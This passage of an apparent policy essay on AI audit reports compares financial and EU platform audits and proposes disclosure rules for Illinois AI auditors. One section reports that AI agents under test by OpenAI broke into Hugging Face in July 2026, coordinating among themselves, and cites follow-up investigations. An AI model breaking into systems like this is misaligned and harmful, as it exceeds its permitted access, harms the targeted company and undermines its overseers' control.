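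Britain introduced a similar requirement earlier, and investors there did not react much either. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023), in *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, concluded that investors had already known about the risks from other sources. This explanation may apply less to AI. Analysts can read a listed company's quarterly results and question its managers, but almost nobody outside an AI developer knows whether it holds its promised safety reviews, so the public could learn something new from even a fairly dull audit report.

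Investor advocates have complained that the American sections now use standardized wording. That is partly unavoidable, since the rule sets out what each entry must cover and many companies face the same difficulties, such as valuing a business they bought. Auditors can also reuse much of last year's text. But auditors can follow the rule by describing a difficult judgment and how they checked it, without saying what they found. Illinois avoids this weakness by requiring auditors to report material deviations.

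### Six weeks after the Hugging Face incident

The AI industry produced a different kind of public report after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On August 26, about six weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own. METR described how many agents had taken part, how they had worked together and what seemed to have motivated them.

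These were investigations of one event, so they are weak evidence of how long a yearly audit should take. Investigators with a specific question can ignore most of what a company does, while an Illinois auditor has to check a list of duties. OpenAI also had more reason than usual to allow publication, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. In an ordinary year, an auditor may find a problem that nobody outside the developer has heard about.

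Still, the reports show that outsiders can publish useful details about a developer's internal systems within weeks. METR had also published opinions on Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic had written the first account of those risks. After the Hugging Face incident, outsiders reconstructed the events themselves, so readers could compare their explanations with OpenAI's. Readers could make a similar comparison with an Illinois audit report if the auditor described what happened in each serious lapse as well as which rule the developer broke.

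### Features that made reports informative

The European audits suggest several features that Illinois auditors could adopt. The Act requires only some of them.

| Feature | What readers gained | Required in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion on each duty | Comparisons across 23 services | No, only an overall verdict and material deviations |
| The company's own benchmarks | Facebook's 72-hour limit | Not expressly |
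| A description of missing evidence | The risk assessment that X did not produce | Only if it is part of a material deviation |
| The auditor's contract | EY's agreement to leave definitions to Meta | No |
| A reply to each recommendation | X's refusal and its reasons | No |
| Audits without gaps between them | A continuous record of compliance | No |

Benchmarks would be especially useful in AI because developers write their own frameworks. If a developer promises to review risks "promptly" after an incident, the auditor should report whether the developer takes that to mean two days or two months. A reader who thinks two months is too long can then criticize the framework, even if the auditor finds that the developer complied with it.

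Better templates alone would not make audit reports informative. FTI and BDO both audited X under the same rules, but FTI was willing to say that X had failed, while BDO withheld judgment on the most serious questions. If Illinois developers can replace a critical auditor without explanation, other auditors will have a reason to be less critical.

US listed companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old one, and the former auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI developers would let readers find out whether a critical auditor had left over a dispute. It would also help to require each new auditor to report what became of the previous auditor's findings, so that a developer could not hide an unresolved problem by switching auditors.
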